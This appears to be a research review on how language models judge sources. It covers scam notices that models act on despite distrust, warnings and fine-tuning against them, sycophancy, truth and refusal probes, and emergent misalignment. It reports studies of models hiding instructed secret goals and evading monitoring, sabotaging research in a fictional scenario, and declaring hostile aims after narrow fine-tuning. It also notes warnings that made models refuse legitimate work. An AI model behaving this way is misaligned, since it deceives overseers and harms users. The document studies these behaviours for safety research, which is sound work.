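Models that can search also tend to stop searching too early. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial internets in which several independent articles supported each true answer. They placed one plausible false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%, even though it could search and read without limit. The models rarely searched further when the evidence conflicted, whereas human fact-checkers avoid this error by checking what others say about a source.

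### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that distrusts a message refuses to act on it. They wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for payments or login details, and 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed deadline or location.

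Each of five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to carry out the notice's request, using simulated tools for submitting forms, sending payments, messaging people and adding calendar events. An action counted as harmful if the model issued a complete command containing the damaging content, such as an account number and a one-time code.

The models often carried out the harmful action even when they distrusted the notice. For notices they had rated 3 or lower, Gemini 3.6 Flash did so 27% of the time, Qwen3-14B 99%, and the other three models between 63% and 73%.

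Some of this is obedience to the user. When the user instead forwarded the notice with the relevant details and asked the model to handle it however it thought best, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and from 67% to 27% for notices the models distrusted, but genuine actions fell by a similar proportion. Making notices look like obvious scams, with spelling mistakes and threats in capital letters, lowered the average rating by almost a whole point but reduced harmful actions by only 5 percentage points.

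"Harmful" is also a strong word for some of the logistics cases. If a notice moves a meeting to another building and the user asks for a calendar entry, the model can't check the notice, and adding the entry is reasonable. Gemini refused every request involving payments or login details but acted on 48% of the logistics notices, even though it gave them an average rating of 1.7. Most people would want an assistant to at least mention such a low rating before acting, and the scoring didn't record whether the models did.

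When Kanaan and colleagues left out the credibility question, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. A test that asks for a rating first therefore makes models look safer than they will be in ordinary use, where nobody asks for one. As a simple precaution, developers could have the model rate a message's credibility before it acts.

### What warnings changed

The researchers tried giving models a short warning that messages about urgent deadlines, account verification or fees are often fraudulent and should be verified independently. The table shows the warning's effect when models also rated each notice.

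| Model | Harmful actions | Harmful, with warning | Genuine actions | Genuine, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

With the warning, Gemini took far fewer harmful actions, but it also stopped doing half of its legitimate work. If genuine actions count as hits and harmful ones as false alarms, its d′, a measure of how well it separates the two, fell from about 1.8 to 1.4. d′ also fell from 1.1 to 0.7 in Llama and by about 0.3 or 0.4 in both Gemma models. These estimates are rough because some rates are so close to 100%, but they don't suggest that the warning made any of the four models more selective about what to act on.

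In an earlier test, three models rated AI-generated narratives and genuine public information. Most of the warnings and other messages moved the models' threshold (the criterion c) more than they improved the models' ability to tell the two apart, measured by AUROC. In Llama, an unrelated message moved c by 0.28 towards doubt and left AUROC unchanged at 0.67. But the plain warning raised Gemma-2-27B's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.82.

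That test has a serious flaw. The researchers asked for misleading narratives, but of the 150 they checked, 114 were true, 28 were unverifiable, 8 were misleading and none was verifiably false, so a model that believed them was often correct. On the 196 notices that really were false, the warning improved discrimination in all five models' ratings but still didn't make the models' actions more selective.

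Kanaan and colleagues also added examples of misinformation to the warning, an approach modeled on how people are inoculated against misinformation. In the main experiment, the warning with examples never reduced harmful actions more than the plain warning did, even when the examples had the same format as the attacks.

A warning can work better when the model has something else to rely on. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had groups of three models debate a question after some had read a false passage. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the groups voted, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. A model that doubts the passage can fall back on its own knowledge, but it would have nothing against which to check a notice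 about a university's deadline.

### Fine-tuning on false notices

Only the last experiment in *Beyond Belief* involved training. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false and 249 genuine notices, all AI-written. They trained the models to carry out the request in each genuine notice. For each false notice, they trained the models to take no action and reply with the same fixed sentence, which said that the message showed signs of being false and told the user to verify it officially. Control models had the same amount of training on genuine notices only.

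The test used 204 real attacks, half of them false claims collected by fact-checkers and half scam text messages, along with 203 genuine requests. The researchers trained each model three times and averaged the results.

| Model and test | Harmful, untrained | Harmful, control | Harmful, trained | Genuine, control | Genuine, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
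| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Comparing the trained models with the matched control shows what the false notices taught them. For a developer deciding whether to use the method, though, this comparison overstates the benefit, because training on genuine requests alone made models more willing to act on anything. Compared with the untrained models, harmful actions still fell sharply, from 77.5% to 27.3% in Llama and from 86.8% to 15.5% in Gemma.

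The training, unlike the warning, made the models' actions more selective. The untrained models carried out 97.5% of genuine requests. With the rating question, d′ rose from about 1.2 to 2.4 in Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 in Gemma. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that discrimination can transfer, because the models had trained on synthetic notices but the attacks were real.

The models were less protected when they weren't asked for a rating, but they hadn't necessarily forgotten what they had learned. Without the question, Gemma carried out more of the attacks and more of the genuine requests, and its d′ was about 2.5, if anything higher than with the question. The rating question mainly made it more reluctant to act. Llama's results were less reassuring, because its d′ fell to about 1.9 without the question, and its three training runs differed so much that the reduction in harmful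 actions compared with the control might be zero.

In the training pair that Kanaan and colleagues print in full, the fake notice says that a fictional university is closing for two weeks and that students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by 5 PM. The genuine notice, from the same university, invites students to register for a volunteer fair. A model could learn to tell these apart by checking whether the message threatens anyone, but not by checking the sender, which is the same in both.

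This training teaches a model to distrust a kind of message rather than a source, which is useful against scams. Real scams also tend to be urgent and threatening, and the genuine requests in the test came from the same process as those in training. A harder test would include urgent requests that are genuine, such as those from a bank that has frozen an account or a campus that is closing for a storm. The trained model might refuse those too.

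The test also resembled the training, with the same four tools and the same kind of request. It shows transfer from synthetic messages to real ones within one task, but not whether the models would be more careful with a dubious web page or a legal brief. Giving the trained models a warning with examples reduced harmful actions further, to 13% and 7%, but they then carried out only 76% and 72% of genuine requests. The researchers advise against combining the warning with training.

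### Learning whom to trust from a track record

Training a model to weigh sources requires sources that differ in reliability and some way to tell which are more reliable. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses track records for this. Before answering a question, the model sees the answers of several other models, called peers, along with the same peers' answers to earlier questions.

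Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate r from a source's record. If a source has been right s times out of n, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For a peer that has been right five times out of five, the estimate is 86%, which leaves room for a mistake on the sixth question. The model's task is harder because the history doesn't show which of the earlier answers were right, so the model has to mark them itself.

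Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach this skill. Zhou and colleagues showed a small Qwen model two peers, one that had always been right and one that had always been wrong. After training with a reward for correct final answers, the model got 86.5% of mathematics problems right. The researchers then swapped the peers, so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. If the model had relied on these records, its accuracy would have collapsed, but it fell only to 81.1%. The model had learned to judge the arguments and mostly ignore who was making them. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy was 48.7%.

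Their method separates the judgement of the source from the judgement of the answer:

1. The model reads only the history, summarizes how well each peer did, and names the most reliable one. It earns a point for naming the right peer.
2. The model reads its own summary, the new question and the peers' new answers. It earns a point for answering correctly.

Hiding the new question during the first step matters. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same rewards to a model that could see everything at once, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 73% to 62%. It had learned the shortcut of guessing which peer was reliable from the current answers.

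In the hardest test, one peer was always right and three argued skilfully for wrong answers. On questions from many academic subjects, Qwen3-4B scored 90% when trained with the two-step method and 79% when trained without the history. On graduate-level science, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70%, a gain of only three questions out of 40.

Zhou and colleagues report that the method "generalizes well", meaning that it still helped when they increased the number of peers from two to four or the history from two rounds to eight. This is evidence of transfer to more peers or a longer history, but the training and test questions came from the same dataset, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on science questions could identify which legal commentator to trust. Because the model has to judge the peers' earlier answers itself, the method should work worst in subjects where the model's own knowledge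 is weak, which is where a reliable source would help most.

The method can also create too much trust. Gemini 3 Flash used the two steps without extra training, and its accuracy fell by more than 40 points when a peer with a perfect record gave a wrong answer. The drop shows that the model was using the record, and that a source could build a good reputation and then exploit it.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested whether a source's good record in one domain leads models to trust him in others. In an invented village, one man had correctly forecast the river's level in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. All six models trusted the better forecaster more on new river forecasts. Five also trusted him more when he blamed a fever on nearby goat pens, but hardly more when he blamed it on spirits. They trusted even his natural explanations less if he said a river spirit had given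 him his forecasts.

Skill with rivers gives a person no authority on spirits and little on fevers, so the models may have been following a general sense of what sounds scientific. Another of Guan's experiments supports this explanation. People found meaningless New Age statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader, while most models preferred the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, most models switched to the physicist, although the new statements were just as meaningless. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, but it suggests that models give a lot of weight to whether the words suit the speaker.

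### The user as a source

A chatbot's most frequent source is its user. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and developers have trained against it more than against other kinds of misplaced trust.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used a model's own behaviour as the training target. They asked it a plain multiple-choice question and recorded its response. They then added a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong answer, and fine-tuned the model to give the same response as before. A second version trained the model to match its internal activity on the plain question instead of its response.

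The training used three sets of questions about science and reasoning, and the test used MMLU, a different set covering many academic subjects. Both versions of the training made models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agree with the user's wrong answers less often, and training on the words did not lower their accuracy on ordinary questions. Resistance to this kind of pressure therefore carried over to new questions and subjects.

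The pressure stayed much the same on the new questions, with the user suggesting an answer in the prompt. Users can also object after the model has answered, claim to be a doctor, or repeat the same point five times with growing irritation. Success on a new question set is weak evidence that a model would resist these other kinds of pressure. Resisting them could require the same skill, but a model could also pass the test by learning to ignore sentences like "I like answer A".

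A deeper problem is that the method trains the model to ignore the user's suggested answer. By Bayes' rule, that is correct only if the user is no more accurate than chance. The suggested answer was always wrong in the training data, so ignoring it never made the model less accurate. Real users are often right, particularly about their own work, and the training data has no examples of the model accepting a good correction.

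Shapira and colleagues give some reason to worry. They compared how often models changed an answer in response to suggestions from a user and from a source the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. The suggestion was wrong in half of the questions and corrected a mistake by the model in the other half.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the trustworthy source's answer |
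|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |

Opus 5 rejected most corrections from both users and experts, and treated the two almost the same. Sonnet 5 distinguished between them more, but was much too easily persuaded. A test of sycophancy alone would still rank Opus 5 far above Sonnet 5. Among the other models too, those that resisted users more also resisted good sources more.

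The usual remedies for sycophancy reduced models' trust in experts as well as in users. Instructions against sycophancy had this effect even though they mentioned only the user, and so did pushing the model's internal activity away from agreement. Across models and methods, the two reductions had a correlation of about 0.9. When the researchers removed a very small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, while their other abilities stayed largely intact.

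Models agreed with the user's false belief about equally often whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. If they had been flattering the user, they should have agreed less often when only the grader would see it. They seem instead to give too much weight to whatever is in the prompt, which helps explain why reducing that weight affects good and bad sources alike.

None of these remedies was training against sycophancy, so they don't prove that consistency training has the same drawback. Researchers could easily check by adding correct suggestions to the test and counting how many the model accepts. They could also add correct suggestions to the training data, so that a model could no longer get a perfect score by ignoring every suggestion. Becker and colleagues point to 2025 work by Stengel-Eskin and others on training models to resist harmful persuasion while accepting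 beneficial corrections.

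## Which signals of doubt a model shares across domains

The usual methods for reducing sycophancy also made models ignore experts, which suggests that trust in users and trust in experts depend on some of the same internal mechanisms. The more the health-trained model uses the same mechanisms to judge supplement advertisements, legal citations and its own guesses, the more its training should transfer between them.

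### Reading a signal does not prove that the model uses it

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. In Llama-3.3-70B the list has 8,192 numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers train to read information from these numbers. If h is the list of activations, the probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

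p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

To test whether a model's activations indicate that an answer is wrong, researchers record the activations for many right and wrong answers and choose the w and b that best separate the two groups. They can test for transfer by applying the same w and b to activations for answers from another domain.

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can also get a direction by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from the average for another. They compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. To see what a direction d does, they steer the model by adding a multiple α of d to the activations h while the model writes: h′ = h + αd.

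A probe can succeed by detecting information that the rest of the model doesn't use, so researchers need steering or some other intervention to show that the model uses the signal. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a likely example of such unused information. They told models to explain an answer either to a PhD researcher or to a five-year-old. In the larger Qwen models, a probe could identify the audience named in the prompt almost perfectly, but steering along the probe's direction hardly changed how the models wrote. The signal may still have some effect, because steering the largest model along six directions at once sharply raised its score for adapting to the audience, although that test had only 16 questions.

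### Confidence in calculation and confidence in recall

Several results suggest that a model's confidence has a different basis in different domains. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, before they tried a set of questions, whether they could answer them. Moran and Whiting then trained a simple classifier to predict from the models' written deliberations whether the answers would be right, using counts of features such as hedges, digits, sentences and words like "wait".

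The classifier's AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.77 on new questions from the benchmark it was trained on. It was close to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the classifier was transferred between calculation and factual recall. Transfer between two mathematical benchmarks worked reasonably well (0.64 and 0.68). A classifier trained on general knowledge scored 0.67 on legal questions, but one trained on legal questions scored only 0.51 on general knowledge.

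The classifier used words rather than activations, so it might have failed only because models express doubt about a calculation differently from doubt about a date. But Moran and Whiting also found that the models differed in how they reached their judgements. When asked whether they could solve a mathematical problem, models trained to reason often solved it. This supports the earlier suggestion that mathematics gives a model a calculation to check.

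Much of what looks like self-knowledge in this experiment was a general impression of which questions are hard. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about difficulty and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The average judgement of all the models usually predicted one model's success better than that model's own repeated judgements did. For GPT-4o on mathematics, for example, the group's average had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o's own judgements. Models that said yes more often than others on one set of questions also tended to do so on another, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. This correlation covers only two benchmarks, but it suggests that a model's readiness to say yes is more general than its ability to tell which questions it will get right.

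Probes that read activations have also failed to transfer between domains. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly from its activations before it answered. Kale first trained a probe to recognise right answers from the activations after the model had answered. Kale then trained a second predictor, which used only the activations from before the answer, to match the first probe's estimates by minimising the squared difference.

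The method worked within a domain. On factual questions, an ordinary probe trained on the activations from before the answer had an AUROC of 0.70, the new predictor reached 0.73, and the probe using activations from after the answer reached 0.76. Given enough training examples, predictors trained on two sets of questions also worked better than ordinary probes on a third set from the same domain. But neither method worked between factual recall, logic and mathematics. The average ECE was between 0.55 and 0.63 for both, whatever the number of training examples.

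That ECE is remarkably high because Kale chose the questions so that models got between 35% and 65% right. A predictor that always output 50% would have had an ECE of at most 0.15. The predictors must have output extreme confidence scores largely regardless of whether the answers were right. One possible reason is that activations for a mathematical problem differ from those for a trivia question in many ways unrelated to confidence, and these differences pushed the scores far too high or too low. If so, the predictors could still have ranked the answers fairly well, which ECE doesn't measure.

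CoCal, however, did transfer from mathematics to factual questions. Unlike Kale's predictor, it could use the activity that produced the answer. Mathematics and factual recall therefore seem to share a signal, but a simple probe trained on one domain may miss it.

Cacioli also found differences between subjects, but these are weaker evidence for separate signals, because one shared signal could be noisier in some subjects than in others. In Llama-3-Instruct, confidence removed 35% of the uncertainty about answers on sport but only 14% on science and technology. In the version without instruction training, the range across subjects was only 26% to 33%, so instruction training may have made the signal less uniform.

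### A shared sense of truth with gaps

The best evidence for shared signals comes from research on how models represent truth. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues collected true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for one kind of statement and tested them on the others. The probes transferred well, so roughly the same direction in the activations separated true from false statements about the boiling point of water and about who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*.

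The same probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model answered a science question, then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected a false statement. But a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

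Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has many directions for truth, some shared by all domains, some by a few, and some specific to one. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of these and fails wherever the domain-specific part gives wrong answers. To separate them, the researchers repeatedly trained a probe on all the domains and removed its direction from the activations. After removing the shared directions, they could still find others that worked in one domain and performed close to chance elsewhere. This resembles the evidence on people, whose ability to judge themselves appears to be partly general but mostly specific to a domain.

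The joint probe's success shows that a common direction exists, but it was tested on new examples from domains it had trained on, so the result doesn't show that it would work on an unfamiliar kind of lie. Ying and colleagues cite better evidence of such transfer from a 2024 study by Liu, Chen, Cheng and He. In that study, probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to new tasks, while those trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy.

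The researchers could also predict how well a probe with weights w₁ would work in a domain where another probe had weights w₂, using

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ describes how the activations vary together in the test data. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.98), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the scores the two probes give to the same texts. It is therefore not very surprising that a probe works in a new domain when it agrees with the probe trained there. The formula also can't tell a developer in advance whether a probe will transfer to a domain with no labelled examples, because someone has to train the second probe first.

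A common direction may have little effect on the model's behaviour. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along directions specific to one domain, the ratio of a right answer's probability to a wrong answer's rose by about 5% on average. Steering along the common direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the test included only factual questions, whereas the common direction came partly from sycophancy data. But if the model doesn't use the common direction to choose its answers, making that direction clearer might not make the model more truthful.

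The probes may have failed on sycophancy because the model represents flattering a user differently from other falsehoods, or because the user had persuaded the model, so there was no lie to detect. Shapira's experiment with a private grader favours the second explanation. In either case, post-training, which includes fine-tuning, appears to make sycophancy harder to detect with probes trained on other kinds of truth. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, these probes detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after it.

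Other signals about a model's situation seem to carry over to new tasks. Li, Bai and colleagues trained probes on mathematical and academic questions to detect six states, including the model's belief in its own ability and how risky a mistake seemed. On short factual questions, the probes were right 81% of the time on average in Qwen models and 54% in Llama-4-Scout, where guessing would give 50%. However, the researchers set up each state with the same phrases in training and testing, such as telling the model that it often makes mistakes, so a probe could succeed by recognising the phrase. Steering Qwen3-14B towards greater belief in its ability raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 25% to 44%, so at least one of the signals affects behaviour. But none of the six states is a judgement about whether a particular answer is right.

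### Declining for different reasons

A model may decline a question because it doesn't know the answer, the question is ambiguous, or answering would be harmful. The replies can look alike, and two recent experiments tested whether the model's internal signals are alike too.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In each set, one was unanswerable because it concerned something invented, one was harmful or invaded someone's privacy, and the other two were acceptable versions of these. They subtracted the activations for each acceptable version from those for its counterpart, which gave one direction for ignorance and one for harm. In six models, the cosine similarity of the two directions ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

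A probe trained to recognise harmful requests was 80% to 86% accurate on unanswerable ones, but a probe trained on unanswerable requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on harmful ones. The signals for these two reasons to decline separated clearly only in the final layers. There, the shared direction was associated with words like "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues infer that the model first commits to declining and then specifies why.

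In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared all three reasons in two small models and found much less overlap. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine between the directions was 0.19 for ignorance and harm, 0.16 for ambiguity and ignorance, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in the model's activation space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but the true chance level is probably higher because activations vary mostly along a few directions.

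Differences in method explain at least some of the disagreement. Son's group matched the topics of harmful and unanswerable requests, used the layer where the directions were most similar, and kept only sets where all six models declined the harmful and unanswerable requests and answered the other two. The shared direction they found may therefore represent the upcoming refusal more than the recognition of a problem. Itai and colleagues used different topics for each reason for refusal and compared directions from different layers, which would lower the cosine similarities.

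Even a small overlap between directions affected behaviour. Weakening the harm direction in Qwen3-4B also made the model decline fewer questions about things it didn't know. When asked who played an invented character in a film, it originally couldn't recall any such character, but after the change it made up an actress. Weakening the ambiguity direction also made it decline fewer questions it couldn't answer, but hardly affected its refusal of harmful requests. A developer who tries to make a model less quick to refuse requests as harmful could therefore make it more likely to invent facts.

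### Does a less sycophantic model refuse more?

If sycophancy is part of why models comply with harmful requests, a less sycophantic model should refuse more of them. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested this by training three Qwen models as well as probing them. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then picked out the feature that differed most between flattering and independent answers to the same requests.

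They then fine-tuned each model on sycophantic answers mixed with ordinary instructions, while adding the sycophancy feature to its activations. Because the feature was already present, training put less pressure on the weights to produce it. After training, they removed the feature and compared the models with others fine-tuned on the same answers without it.

In the largest model, which has 35 billion parameters, sycophancy was 62% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, but the refusal rate for harmful requests was only 2.1% higher in relative terms. In the smallest model, refusals fell. Adding random features could increase refusals just as much. The feature's weak effect on refusals is surprising, because a seventh of the pairs used to find it were about harmful requests.

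The benefit of reducing sycophancy carried over to refusal mainly when the request included social pressure, as the old theory of identical elements would predict. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers had made the models much less likely to refuse a harmful request that ended with a plea to comply. In selected versions of the largest model, adding the feature during training prevented about 95% of this drop. The experiment limited how much sycophancy the models learned from bad examples, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers made an ordinary chatbot less sycophantic.

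### What this predicts for training

If calculation and recall depend on partly different signals, confidence training should transfer better within each than between them. Training experiments support this only in part. Models trained on mathematics lost much of their gain elsewhere, but training on HotpotQA mostly carried over well, in one case even to school mathematics. A failed probe therefore doesn't limit what training can achieve, because training can change the activations that a probe only reads.

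The shared direction for declining implies that a model's willingness to decline should spread to more domains than its ability to recognise a particular reason to decline. The contrast between two training experiments, the payphone experiment and the one on judging passages, has confirmed this more directly.

Son's group found uneven transfer between harm and ignorance, which suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests would make it admit ignorance more often, and that the reverse effect would be weaker. Nobody has properly tested this. The group did train models on both behaviours, and found that teaching refusal of harmful requests first reduced general ability more than teaching it second, but that doesn't show whether training either behaviour improves the other. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on each behaviour and giving both copies both kinds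 of request, along with matched requests that deserve an answer.

The truth probes failed on sycophancy, which suggests that a model trained to doubt false statements could still be swayed just as easily by a confident user. This prediction is still open, because Wang's experiment tested a different link, from sycophancy to harmful requests. Confidence training may also do little for source skepticism, since practice at rating answers didn't even help models compare two questions.

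Probes trained on many domains succeed, which supports the prediction that training a model to be skeptical in more varied domains makes its skepticism transfer more widely. But a model has to act on a shared signal, while a probe only has to detect it, and Ying's steering results give some reason to doubt that a model would act on it.

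## When narrow training changes a model broadly

In most of the experiments so far, improvements in judgement faded as the tests became less like the training material. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a change that spread much further. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, it gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including that it would harm people and wanted to take over the world. The training data contained no such statements. They called this emergent misalignment. Training a model to check supplement advertisements might similarly make it more careful in general.

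### How often it happens

In Betley's best-known result, 20% of answers were misaligned, but the researchers had picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They ran a much larger test, with 240 unfinished sentences that suggest no particular ending, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code to control for the effects of fine-tuning in general. The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code completed that sentence by ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

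GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both of their training runs. Three others did so in one of two runs. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of the effect, though a few very large models account for most of that correlation. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is just as large and became misaligned in only one run.

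The misalignment also appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it, the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping early. A checkpoint counted as "safe" if the model's difference from the secure-code copy was not statistically significant, which doesn't rule out a small change.

Truthfulness is closer to skepticism than general conduct is, and it declined more often. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell significantly in 13 training runs, while general conduct got worse in seven. Five of the 15 affected runs showed both problems, so a developer who checks only for hostile answers would miss most of the models that had become less truthful.

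The training material matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. Stopping training early never prevented the misalignment without losing more than a tenth of the task performance. Some of the test sentences concern safety and harm, so this was partly near transfer. TruthfulQA scores fell in seven of the 12 models.

### A change of character

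A common explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. During pre-training, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of authors, and later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. A helpful assistant would rarely put security holes in someone's code without a warning. Training on such code therefore makes a different character more likely, and the model then answers other questions in that character.

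Bayes' rule shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the odds are initially 10,000 to 1 that the writer is the helpful assistant and not a malicious author, and that the malicious author is ten times as likely as the assistant to hide a security hole. After four examples with hidden security holes, the two are equally likely, and after eight, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the writer is malicious.

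Fine-tuning doesn't actually apply Bayes' rule, and the timing doesn't fit this version of the theory well. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen about 1,000 examples and learned 93% of the task before its behavior changed measurably. It seems to have learned a narrow rule about code first, then changed more broadly with further training. Two other runs fit the theory better, because truthfulness fell from the start. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that behaved best before training worsened the most, which suggests that training weakens good conduct rather than adding a malicious persona. They caution that these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

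Two studies give more direct evidence that character matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which it could sabotage research. The model sabotaged the research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents describing how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples. The models could still end up with different values.

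### A bad habit with no examples of it

A model can also pick up a habit from training data that contains no examples of it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% after preference training, which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Only 11 examples in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't wrongly give way in any of them.

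For about half the data, a large Qwen model had written every preferred reply and a small one every rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way to users. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models with other pairs of teachers, and found that the student's rate of giving way rose with

ln(s₁/s₂)

where s₁ is the rate for the teacher that wrote the preferred replies and s₂ the rate for the other teacher. This accounted for 76% of the variation between students. Training on the original Qwen pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping which replies were preferred reduced it to 0.6%.

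The user was always wrong in this test, so a rate of 0.6% could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness. For the health-trained model, the experiment suggests that the choice of teacher matters as well as the content of the training replies. If the teacher that writes the preferred replies is more dismissive than the other teacher, the student may become dismissive even though every reply is sensible.

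### Admitting a mistake and knowing about one

Honesty learned from narrow training can also generalize surprisingly far. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues about school subjects. Each of the 385 questions appears twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

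In test tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, the model's instructions gave it a secret goal and ordered it not to reveal that goal. In one task, the model had to book every visitor on American Airlines even though other flights were far cheaper. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and it claimed to have a secret goal in at most 1% of cases where it had none.

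The training didn't make the model behave any better. It still carried out the secret goals, and evaded monitoring, about as often as before.

The secret airline preference was written in the prompt, so the model only had to be willing to reveal what it had been told to hide. This makes the transfer from a school quiz less mysterious than it looks.

That willingness to doubt, check or admit something is a disposition, whereas knowing what deserves doubt is a skill. A disposition resembles the threshold in signal detection theory, but it also covers whether a model reports or acts on what it has detected. A model that has the information it needs but still responds wrongly lacks only the disposition. Researchers can check separately whether it has that information, for example by changing the instructions or by training a probe on the model's internal activity.

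In the experiment, asking the model whether it had done anything harmful worked less well than asking whether it had a secret goal, which supports the distinction. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to goals that were undesirable but not clearly harmful, such as the expensive flights. To answer the questions about harm, the model had to judge whether its goal was harmful as well as be honest.

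### The statistics a model made up

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained an "honest persona", a small set of additional weights that is off while the model answers and on while it reviews the answer. Their training data covered 11 kinds of problem, including flattery, oversimplification and invented statistics. In Qwen3-14B, the reviews' verdicts were correct 93.9% of the time on kinds of problem included in training and 90.6% on kinds left out. A linear probe's accuracy dropped further, from 88.2% to 81.0%.

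The exception was fabricated statistics, which reviewers detected very badly unless they had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model can recognize when it is flattering someone, but may not recognize that it has invented a number. To do so, it would have to distinguish invented numbers from remembered ones, so a tendency to confess would not be enough.

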